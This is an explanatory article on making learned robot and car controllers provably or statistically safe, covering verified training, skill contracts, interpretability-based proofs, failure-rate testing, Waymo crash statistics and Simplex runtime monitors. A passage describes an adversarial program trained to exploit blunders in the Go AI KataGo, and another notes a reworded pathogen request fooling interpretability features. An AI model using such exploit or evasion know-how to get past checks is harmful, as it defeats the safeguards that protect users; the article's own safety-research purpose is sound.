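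A safety proof about a program that copies a network also holds for the network if the program can tolerate output errors at least as large as the greatest difference between their outputs. For example, if the program would stay safe even with its output off by 0.3, and a verifier proves that the network's output is always within 0.2 of the program's, then the network is safe too. But to prove the 0.2 bound, the verifier has to analyse the whole network again.

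### Training a network for the verifier

If the network itself has to be deployed, the simplest way to make it easier to verify is to keep it small and give it few inputs. The wheeled robots that Amir and colleagues tested, for example, had networks with 32 ReLUs. This approach isn't an option for a policy that works from camera images.

Another way is to change what the training penalises. Ordinary training evaluates the network at single points, such as a speed of 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, where the braking network should output −5. Training against verified bounds takes a small box around the point, say 19.9 to 20.1 m/s and 40.9 to 41.1 m, and uses bound propagation to compute limits on the output for the whole box. It penalises the network if the upper limit is above −5, even if the output at the centre is correct. This pushes the weights towards values that give tight limits, for example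 by keeping most ReLUs clearly on or clearly off throughout the box.

The set-trained controller of the obstacle-avoiding robot was much faster to verify, but training a network for verification can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), Alessandro De Palma and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to resist colour changes of up to 8/255. Their network classified about 53% of ordinary test images correctly, and for about 35% they could prove that no such change would make the answer wrong. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly but come with almost no such proofs. Controllers with a few measured inputs probably lose less accuracy, because the functions they must learn are much simpler.

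A policy and its certificate can also be trained together. Suppose the system is again x' = x + u, with the one-weight policy u = kx. Each step multiplies |x| by |1 + k|. For k = −2.2 this factor is 1.2, so the system overshoots by more each time and no Lyapunov function exists. A training program that adjusts only the certificate would therefore never find a valid one. If the program can also adjust the policy, a penalty on every state where |x| grows will push k above −2, which makes a proof possible.

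The drawback of this method is harder to see, because training excludes any behaviour for which it finds no certificate. The proved region may also be small. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Haoyu Li and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the region step by step during training, and reports proved regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume that earlier methods achieved. The very large factors arise partly because some earlier methods had proved only small regions.

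### Splitting a task into skills with contracts

A robot that fetches a cup has to find it, grasp it, carry it and put it down. The whole run may be too hard to verify even when each skill can be verified separately. Combining the separate results requires a contract for each skill, which specifies a set of start states, a set of end states and a probability p. The contract holds if, from every start state, the skill reaches one of its end states with probability at least p.

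If the end states of each skill lie inside the start states of the next, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds is at least the product of the probabilities. Ten skills at 99% give

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or 90.4%. For a sequence of ten to succeed 99% of the time, each skill needs about 99.9%.

The condition on the states is easy to break. Suppose the grasping skill's contract allows the cup to end up tilted by up to 15 degrees, but the contract for carrying only covers tilts of up to 10 degrees. Even if both contracts are correct, neither covers carrying a cup tilted by 12 degrees. The true chance of success from there could be anything, so the product is no longer reliable. Someone has to tighten the first contract or widen the second, and then verify that skill again.

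The probability also has to hold for every start state, not just on average. Suppose a skill always succeeds from half of its start states and 98% of the time from the other half. Its average in tests is 99%. But if the previous skill always ends in the harder half, the right figure is 98%, and ten such skills in a row succeed only about 82% of the time. When the guarantee holds for every start state, the success probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that the skills fail independently.

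Cyrus Neary and colleagues built a training method on such contracts in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022). It starts from a small model of the task in which each step is a skill with an unknown probability of success. The method computes how reliable each skill must be for the whole task to meet its target, then trains the skills separately. If a skill falls short, the method puts its measured reliability into the model and recomputes the plan. The new plan may require other skills to be more reliable, or it may avoid the weak one. Neary and colleagues prove that the whole task meets its target if every skill meets its contract.

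The experiments used simulated mazes, and the success probabilities came from test runs, so the overall guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. Splitting can also make behaviour less efficient. A single policy might tilt the cup upright while moving, but the contracts may force the robot to finish one action before it starts the next.

The main benefit is that an engineer who retrains the grasping skill has to verify only that skill, as long as its contract stays the same. This gives learned skills some of the structure that lets people prove large programs correct one function at a time.

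### Keeping skills as code

Some skills can be written as programs instead of neural networks. A language model can write the program, and a software verifier can then check it against a written contract. For the braking car, the contract might require an acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s², and exactly −5 whenever the gap fails the test. Several existing tools can check this automatically for a program of a few lines.

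Language models have become fairly good at writing code together with a machine-checked proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs that provably meet them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave most proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires the model to write more of the proof itself.

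These figures are from September 2025 and are probably too low for current models. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best success rate on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. But much of the benchmark consists of short, self-contained functions, and a high score on those doesn't show that a model could verify a whole robot's software.

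As proofs become easier to produce, errors in the specification matter more. Suppose the braking contract omits the term vT, the distance the car covers in one period at its current speed. At 20 m/s the contract then requires a gap of only 40.81 m before the car may accelerate. The verifier will accept a program that meets this contract. But with a gap of 41 m, the car can accelerate for a tenth of a second, after which it has 38.99 m left and needs 40.80 m to stop.

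Other specifications are too weak. Even the correct contract allows a program that always brakes. If a contract applies only when two contradictory conditions hold, any program satisfies it.

These risks grow if a language model also writes the specification. In *Verina* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best model's specifications accepted all correct results and rejected all wrong ones in only about half of the tasks. One partial remedy is to check that the specification accepts known good outputs and rejects known bad ones. A stronger remedy is to prove that it implies a more basic property. The induction for the braking car does this by deriving "never hits the obstacle" from the rule, and the proof would fail if the rule left out vT.

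Robot programs also usually call learned components, such as a function that estimates a cup's position from an image. The verifier can check the program only by assuming a contract for that function, such as an error of at most one centimetre. If no one can prove that the function meets this contract, the proof of the program remains conditional on that assumption.

### Using a network's mechanism to shorten a proof

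The remaining idea is to keep the network and work out how its weights and internal values produce its outputs, which is called mechanistic interpretability. If a network turns out to follow a simple method, it might be possible to prove the method correct without checking most of the individual cases.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on a task simple enough to understand fully. The network has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies of a one-layer transformer, each with about 8,300 weights. On average, the copies were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

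The networks use attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each input contributes, to give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one lower. They then copy the number with the most weight.

Each proof has two parts. People first prove that a program outputs a valid lower bound on the accuracy of any network of this form. They then run the program on a particular network. The proof's length is essentially the program's running time. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

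| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof using more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one technique for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on attention averaging its inputs. The network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, made from that sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other. The proof is about four million times shorter than trying every sequence, with a loss of less than five percentage points.

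Bounds can easily become too pessimistic without the technique missing from the last row. Suppose one part of a network contributes −10 for some inputs, another part contributes +10 for exactly the same inputs, and both contribute 0 for the rest. The sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gives a lower bound of −10. The technique removes this error by moving the shared variation into one part before taking the worst case.

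Gross and colleagues also measured how much of the network each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers it uses without explaining their values. The count was about a billion for the proof that tries every input, 16,000 for the second strategy, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter proofs. Shorter proofs thus required more understanding of the network, but they gave weaker bounds because the simplified account of the network was not quite accurate. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the account better.

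The main obstacle is bounding the error that the simple explanation leaves. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and the explanation fits their product very well. A proof can save time by approximating each matrix separately instead of computing the product, but it then has to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. For example, a hundred random errors of ±0.1 typically add up to about 1, but the worst case is 10. Unless the proof shows why the errors should cancel, it has to use 10, and further layers can multiply the excess.

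### Explanations that passed and failed

A proof of this kind also tests the explanation behind it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used one to settle a disagreement between two research teams about how small networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Five items have 120 permutations, so the network has to learn 14,400 pairs.

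Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and turned it into a proof. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, computed the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one, and bounded how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right for every pair where the margin is larger than this bound. The idealised network treats all pairs symmetrically, so running it once is enough to find the margin.

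Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with a single hidden layer. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For about half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks did not work as the account describes, and the researchers noticed this only because the proof failed. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave no useful bound for any network.

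Interpretability researchers more often test an explanation by changing part of the network and observing the effect than by proof. Wu and colleagues applied the tests that had supported the earlier explanation to a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still tended to support it. A tight proof is stronger evidence, but a failed proof is harder to interpret because the explanation may be partly right and the proof poorly constructed.

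*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the related task of addition with remainders. It explains a part of the network that earlier work had described only by listing its output for every input. Such a list is accurate but doesn't compress the computation, so it can't shorten a proof.

### Circuits and larger networks

People wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automate a related step with the verifier α,β-CROWN. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a certain behaviour. They usually test it on sample inputs by setting everything outside it to fixed values, often zero, and comparing its outputs with those of the full network. Hadad and colleagues instead use the verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region. Their algorithm starts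 with the full network and removes one component after another, as long as the proof still succeeds.

The experiments used small image networks like those in verification competitions. Circuits from the usual method stayed close to the network throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger, at about 7 to 30 components. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

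A proof about a verified circuit carries over to the original network if the circuit satisfies the property with a margin larger than the proved difference between the two. But the verifier has to analyse the full network many times to find the circuit, so the method saves work only if people later check many properties over the same region. It also cannot handle networks that are too large for the verifier.

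Attempts on language models show how far away those are. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the model's internal values in all layers at once as combinations of a limited number of features. In principle, any crosscoder can be turned into a proof automatically. At each layer, the proof multiplies the accumulated error by the most the layer could amplify it, then adds the layer's own error. If each layer could at most double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about a thousand. The resulting error bounds were informative for a single layer of one type but useless for the whole model.

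Researchers often explain a language model through a simpler network that imitates one of its layers and has features people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) checks these simpler networks. In one example, slightly rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed the subject of the features from pathogens to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on them would have let the reworded request through.

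Ladner and Althoff computed guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in for a layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, can differ from the layer itself. The differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Training the stand-in on whole sets of inputs, much as with the obstacle-avoiding robot, cut the limit by about 90% in the layer they tested. Even then, they could prove that a feature survives rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose prediction changed 21% of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym.

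These limits apply to one layer at a time, for a set of internal values that Ladner and Althoff built from sampled inputs. Verifiers cannot yet propagate a set of sentences through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also works with small neighbourhoods of inputs, and proves statements about attention, such as which words receive the most weight.

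Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of errors instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is working on such estimates. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of test networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC argues that fully understanding a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand a model with billions.

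In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes a more practical target than proof, which is to estimate a network's average error from its weights, without running it on samples, at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computing. Such an estimate could still be wrong. Hilton finds that even producing one can be surprisingly difficult for networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

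## Bounding the failure rate by testing

Nobody can yet prove much about a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, or about the software that drives a robotaxi. But developers can run such a policy many times and count its failures. From that count, they can calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate without knowing the policy's weights or the physics of its environment. The limit has some chance of being wrong, and it applies only to conditions like those of the trials.

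### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. A trial has to be a whole task from start to finish, because errors can compound within a run. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

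The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Fifty trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 5.8%, and 300 support a rate of at most 1%. Lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes ten times as many trials. In civil aviation, a common target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one copy about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies running day and night about 340 years.

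The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty such test series would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular policy is safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, applies this point to cars. It argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so the useful question is how much confidence the test driving adds.

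For example, suppose a car has a serious failure on average either once per 100 million miles or once per 10 million, and it drives 10 million miles without one. Someone who gave the lower rate a 90% chance beforehand should now give it 96%, while someone who gave it 50% should now give it only 71%.

### Trials with some failures

If k of the n trials fail, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. The binomial formula gives that chance exactly. For two failures in 50 trials, the equation is

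(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ + 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.05,

where 1,225 is the number of ways to pick two trials out of 50. The solution is 12.1%, three times the observed rate of 4%. With a single failure it would be 9.1%.

An evaluator who also wants a lower limit can allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Two failures in 50 tests then give an interval of 0.5% to 13.7% for the failure rate.

### Evaluating robot policies

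Robotics researchers often judge a policy on fewer than 50 trials and report only the success rate. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) work out what one can conclude from so few trials. They trained a robot on demonstrations of pouring ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table, and then tested it with other objects added. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when none of the added objects were red, but in only 4 when a second red object was in view.

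At 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 64.1% in the easier setting and at least 3.5% in the harder one. The robot succeeded 76% of the time in the easier setting, but because the lower bound is 64.1%, a user can accept the policy there if they need a 60% success rate but not if they need 70%.

These limits are slightly tighter than the standard exact ones. Because successes come in whole numbers, the standard limits are usually a little looser than 95% confidence requires. Vincent and colleagues avoid this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count.

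Recolouring objects or backgrounds in five simulated tasks badly hurt two of the policies and made little difference to the other three, with no obvious explanation. This is a good reason to test in the new setting instead of guessing which changes are harmless.

A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are, so Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of a score. With 50 trials, a common formula for this adds about 17 percentage points to the observed share of trials above any threshold. If 10% of the trials spilled more than 20 grams of ice, the bound would be 27% of all runs, and the same margin would hold for every other amount at once. A bound for the 20-gram threshold alone would be about 20%.

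When comparing two policies, an evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as one is ahead is more likely to mistake luck for a real difference. If the evaluator applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, two equally good policies will appear to differ about 19% of the time. A sequential test sets a stricter standard at each check, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops such a test for robots and compares it with an ideal test that no evaluator could run, because it requires knowing the true success rates in advance.

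Stopping a test early saves trials, but a trustworthy comparison of two policies can still take about ten times as many as researchers usually run. In one simulated task, both policies succeeded about half the time, and their success rates differed by 16.4 percentage points. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 110 per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Evaluating vision-language-action models takes more trials because they are meant to perform many tasks. Fifty trials on each of a hundred tasks come to 5,000, and about five of the hundred limits on the failure rate could still be wrong. Some groups have responded with larger and more careful experiments. In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute tested large robot policies in about 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the people running the real trials did not know which policy they were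 testing. RoboArena, also from 2025, lets evaluators at several universities choose their own tasks and compare two unnamed policies on each. This covers far more varied scenes than one laboratory could, but it only ranks the policies, and the best one may still fail often.

### How many miles a car has to drive

Serious failures are much rarer on the road than in a robotics laboratory. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

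Even then, a car exactly as safe as a human driver would pass only 5% of the time, since about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a car that is really 20% safer would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, for an 80% chance of showing that it is better. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

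They concluded that developers cannot demonstrate a car's safety by test driving before they release it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has collected its evidence mostly while carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and they were adding about 50 million every quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate.

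With 180 crashes, chance could plausibly move Waymo's rate by about 15% in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap. Most of the dispute is about whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Another possible explanation for the difference is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure, but this can account for only a small part of it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are driven without a passenger. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and in Waymo's figures to March 2026, crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also down by 82%.

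The human benchmark also includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. This partly answers the critics, but it still does not compare Waymo with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

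The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently checked the earlier years by examining 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. It counted only the 64 crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers and an injury crash rate 81% below. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No similar calculation is possible for other companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

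Deaths are still too rare to compare with the human rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95% standard. At 50 million miles a quarter, reaching Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles would take 55 years. Waymo reports fatal crashes only in combination with serious-injury crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer crashes in this combined category, or 55 fewer. This implies about three crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. An exact interval around three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

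The evidence is strong for injury crashes on city streets in five metropolitan areas without much snow, but it doesn't yet include motorways. It covers the whole operation, including staff who answer the cars' requests for help, and averages over every version of the software. Waymo uses a separate safety review to approve each new version.

### Searching for failures

Most random trials are wasted on easy cases. In a simulator, a tester can instead search deliberately for a violating run, which is called falsification. This usually starts with a score for how close a run came to failure. For a car that must not hit a pedestrian, the score could be the smallest gap between them. An optimiser picks a speed, a starting position and a road surface, runs the simulation, and then changes these conditions to make the gap smaller. If the gap reaches zero, the tester has a concrete failure to study.

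A search for failures may find an implausible one, such as a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a wall at exactly the wrong moment. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for plausible failures. It trains a second policy to control the random events in the simulation, such as sensor noise and the pedestrian's movements. This policy earns a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses, so the search tends towards the system's most probable failure.

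Neither method shows how often failures happen. Importance sampling does, by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. Say strong gusts occur in one run in 10,000, and a drone crashes in half of them. The true crash rate is one in 20,000. A tester who puts gusts into half of all simulated runs has made them 5,000 times as common, so each of those crashes counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. A thousand runs should produce about 250 crashes, and

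250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00005,

which is the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need more than six million runs to be as precise.

The method depends on the tester knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the drone also crashes whenever the sun shines straight into its camera, which happens once in a thousand runs, and the tester has not made this more common. There is a 37% chance that none of the thousand test runs includes it. In that case, the estimate would be about 20 times too low, and the tester could not detect the error from the results.

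A search that finds no failures proves even less. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because the optimiser chose the runs, so they are not a random sample of real use. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was, which is hard to measure without knowing where the failures are. In tests by Amir and colleagues on small wheeled robots, a verifier found the violations, and gradient attacks had missed a third of them.

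### The Go program that lost to bad play

The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its failure rate would look tiny if measured in games against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, trained solely to beat KataGo, that won more than 97% of its games against it.

The opponent is not good at Go, but it wins by steering the game into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

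Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. A 2024 follow-up study by Tom Tseng and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but new opponents trained against each defended program still beat it, even though Go has simple, fixed rules and a perfect simulator.

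The high win rate against ordinary opponents and the 97% loss rate are both correct, because they describe different sets of games. Most robots have no opponent looking for their weaknesses, so average performance is a better guide for them than for a Go program. But a robot can also run into a weakness by accident. The robot that poured ice failed in 46 of 50 trials because of a second red object, and finding that weakness didn't require an optimiser.

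### When the limits stop being valid

All the limits in this section assume that the trials are a fair sample of later use. Suppose a policy fails half the time in heavy rain and never otherwise. If it rains heavily in 2% of the trials, the measured failure rate will be about 1%. In a city where it rains heavily 10% of the time, the rate will be 5%. More trials under the original conditions would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

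Trials can also be less independent than they look. Three hundred trials without a failure support a limit of 1% on the failure rate. But if they consist of ten repetitions in each of 30 kitchens, and the policy always does the same thing in the same kitchen, they count as only 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%. Vincent and colleagues also warn against letting conditions change during testing, such as daylight fading between trials, and against continuing until the results look good. They recommend deciding beforehand how many trials to run and how to choose the starting conditions.

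Choosing among policies after the test causes a similar problem. A policy with a true failure rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure. If a team tests 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures. The team will naturally want to deploy that one, but should first test it on new trials.

Retraining a policy after testing can change its behaviour anywhere, so strictly speaking the count of trials restarts from zero. A team that wants to give the earlier trials some weight needs a separate argument, not based on those trials, that the update did no harm.

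Simulators make it practical to run many trials, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world. A million simulated runs without a failure support an upper limit of three failures per million runs. If one real run in a hundred involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a wet floor or a reflection in a glass door, the policy might fail in all of those runs. The real failure rate could then be 1%, over 3,000 times the simulated limit.

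## Overriding the policy at runtime with a proven rule

A robot that has passed a million simulated runs can still fail on its first wet floor, and its policy may be far too large to verify. Engineers can then leave the policy unproved and put a small program, called a runtime monitor, between it and the motors. The monitor checks each action before the robot carries it out. If the action could lead to an accident, a simple fallback controller acts instead. Only the monitor and the fallback need a proof. Zhu and colleagues protected their pendulum network this way, with a one-line program as the fallback.

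### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one if they check its output, which takes far less work than sorting. If its output is out of order, or it takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

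A verified component also lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. Otherwise, a program could pass any test for correct order by always returning 1, 2, 3. The combination is then correct whatever the fast program does, and even if a person does the sorting.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because whether it was right may depend on what happens much later. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the fallback could still cope with the state that the command leads to. If the fallback might not cope, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the command, even though the command may turn out to be wrong.

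Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight-control software is complex and gives the best performance. A second controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which are simple and had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

The fallback does not need to be able to do the policy's job. A delivery robot's fallback, for example, may only be able to stop the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between policy and fallback fundamental to Simplex.

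### What the guarantee depends on

A state is recoverable if the fallback would keep the system safe from that state onward. The monitor accepts an action only if the system will stay safe throughout the next control period and end it in a recoverable state. Otherwise, the fallback acts for that period.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe for ever. An accepted action leads to another recoverable state because the monitor has checked that it does. A rejected action leads to one as well, because the fallback is then in control and can, by definition, carry on safely from wherever it has got to. The argument makes no assumption about how the policy chooses its actions, but it does need several others:

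- The monitor's code computes the consequences of an action correctly.
- The fallback really does keep the system safe from every state in which it may take over.
- The switch comes early enough, allowing for the time that computers and brakes take to respond.
- The sensors' errors stay within a stated limit.
- The world behaves as the environment model assumes.

Sha also requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that both always run on time. Otherwise, a network that uses up all the processor's time could stop the monitor from ever rejecting anything.

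The condition on sensors is often the hardest to meet. If the monitor and the policy detect obstacles through the same camera network, and that network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will let the policy drive into him. The nuclear industry has long dealt with a similar problem. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents, reports that the main worry there is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. In a car, the monitor could measure the gap by radar while the policy uses cameras.

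### The braking rule around an unknown network

The braking rule from the first section can serve as a monitor without changes. Every tenth of a second, the monitor reads the gap d and the speed v and applies the rule's test, which at 20 m/s requires a gap of at least 42.81 m. If the test passes, the car applies the network's acceleration, limited to the range from −5 to 2 m/s². If it fails, the car brakes fully.

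The proof requires that, in every control period, either the test has passed or the brakes are fully applied. The monitor enforces this whatever the network outputs, so the proof would hold even if a random number generator replaced the network. An engineer can also retrain the network every night without changing the proof.

The monitor still has to handle output that isn't a number, such as the error value that computers return for zero divided by zero. Checking whether this value is above or below a limit always gives false, so a carelessly written limiter may let it through. The simplest remedy is for the monitor to brake fully whenever the output is missing, late or not a number.

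Sensor errors and slow brakes raise the threshold. If the measured gap can be off by 0.5 m and the measured speed by 0.2 m/s, the monitor has to use the worst case for both, so the threshold at a measured 20 m/s becomes 44.15 m. If the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the car needs at least another 6 m.

The test assumes that the network is about to accelerate as hard as possible, so it sometimes intervenes when it doesn't need to. For example, it would overrule the network from the first section when it brakes safely at 3 m/s² with a gap of 41 m. A monitor that uses the proposed acceleration would allow this braking, but it needs the extra case that Selvaraj and colleagues added for a car that stops partway through a period.

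A car can drive badly even when a monitor keeps it safe. If the network always outputs full acceleration, the car still satisfies the specification, even though it races towards the obstacle, brakes at the limit, and then creeps forward until it stands less than 1.5 cm away.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. The braking monitor, by contrast, hands control back as soon as the test passes again. Phan and colleagues add a way to hand control back to neural controllers in general, and they retrain the network while the system is running so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions. They tried this on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin.

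### A wet road

Suppose it rains, and the brakes can now slow the car by only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. The car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. The monitor still assumes 5, so it accepts the network's actions until the gap has shrunk to about 42.8 m. It then brakes fully, and the car reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 42.8) ≈ 13.6 m/s,

or 49 km/h. The monitor ran exactly as proved, and the proof contains no mistake. One number in the environment model was wrong.

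With b = 2.5, the threshold would have been 83.6 m. An engineer could use that value on every road, but on a dry road the car would brake about 41 m earlier than it has to.

The monitor can check the environment model as well as the action. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives both kinds of check from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. For actions, it produces a formula like the test above. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how a monitor inserts the controller's actual inputs and outputs into this formula at each step to check whether the safety proof covers the action. For the environment, the monitor checks whether the model allows the change between successive sensor readings.

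A check on the model helps only if it can detect an error while a safe action is still available. On the wet road, the environment check detects the error too late. Full braking should reduce the speed by 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second but reduces it by only 0.25 m/s, so the monitor detects the error after one period. By then the gap is 40.8 m and the car needs 78 m to stop. Gentle braking earlier in the trip would not have revealed the error, because a car can brake at 1 m/s² on either surface.

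*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes one way to handle this, a monitor that allows an action only if it is safe under every plausible model and drops a model when its predictions turn out wrong. The car would start with both the dry and the wet model and use the threshold of 83.6 m. If a hard brake then slowed it at 5 m/s², it could drop the wet model and use 42.8 m. This assumes that the road around the next bend has the same grip, which may not be true.

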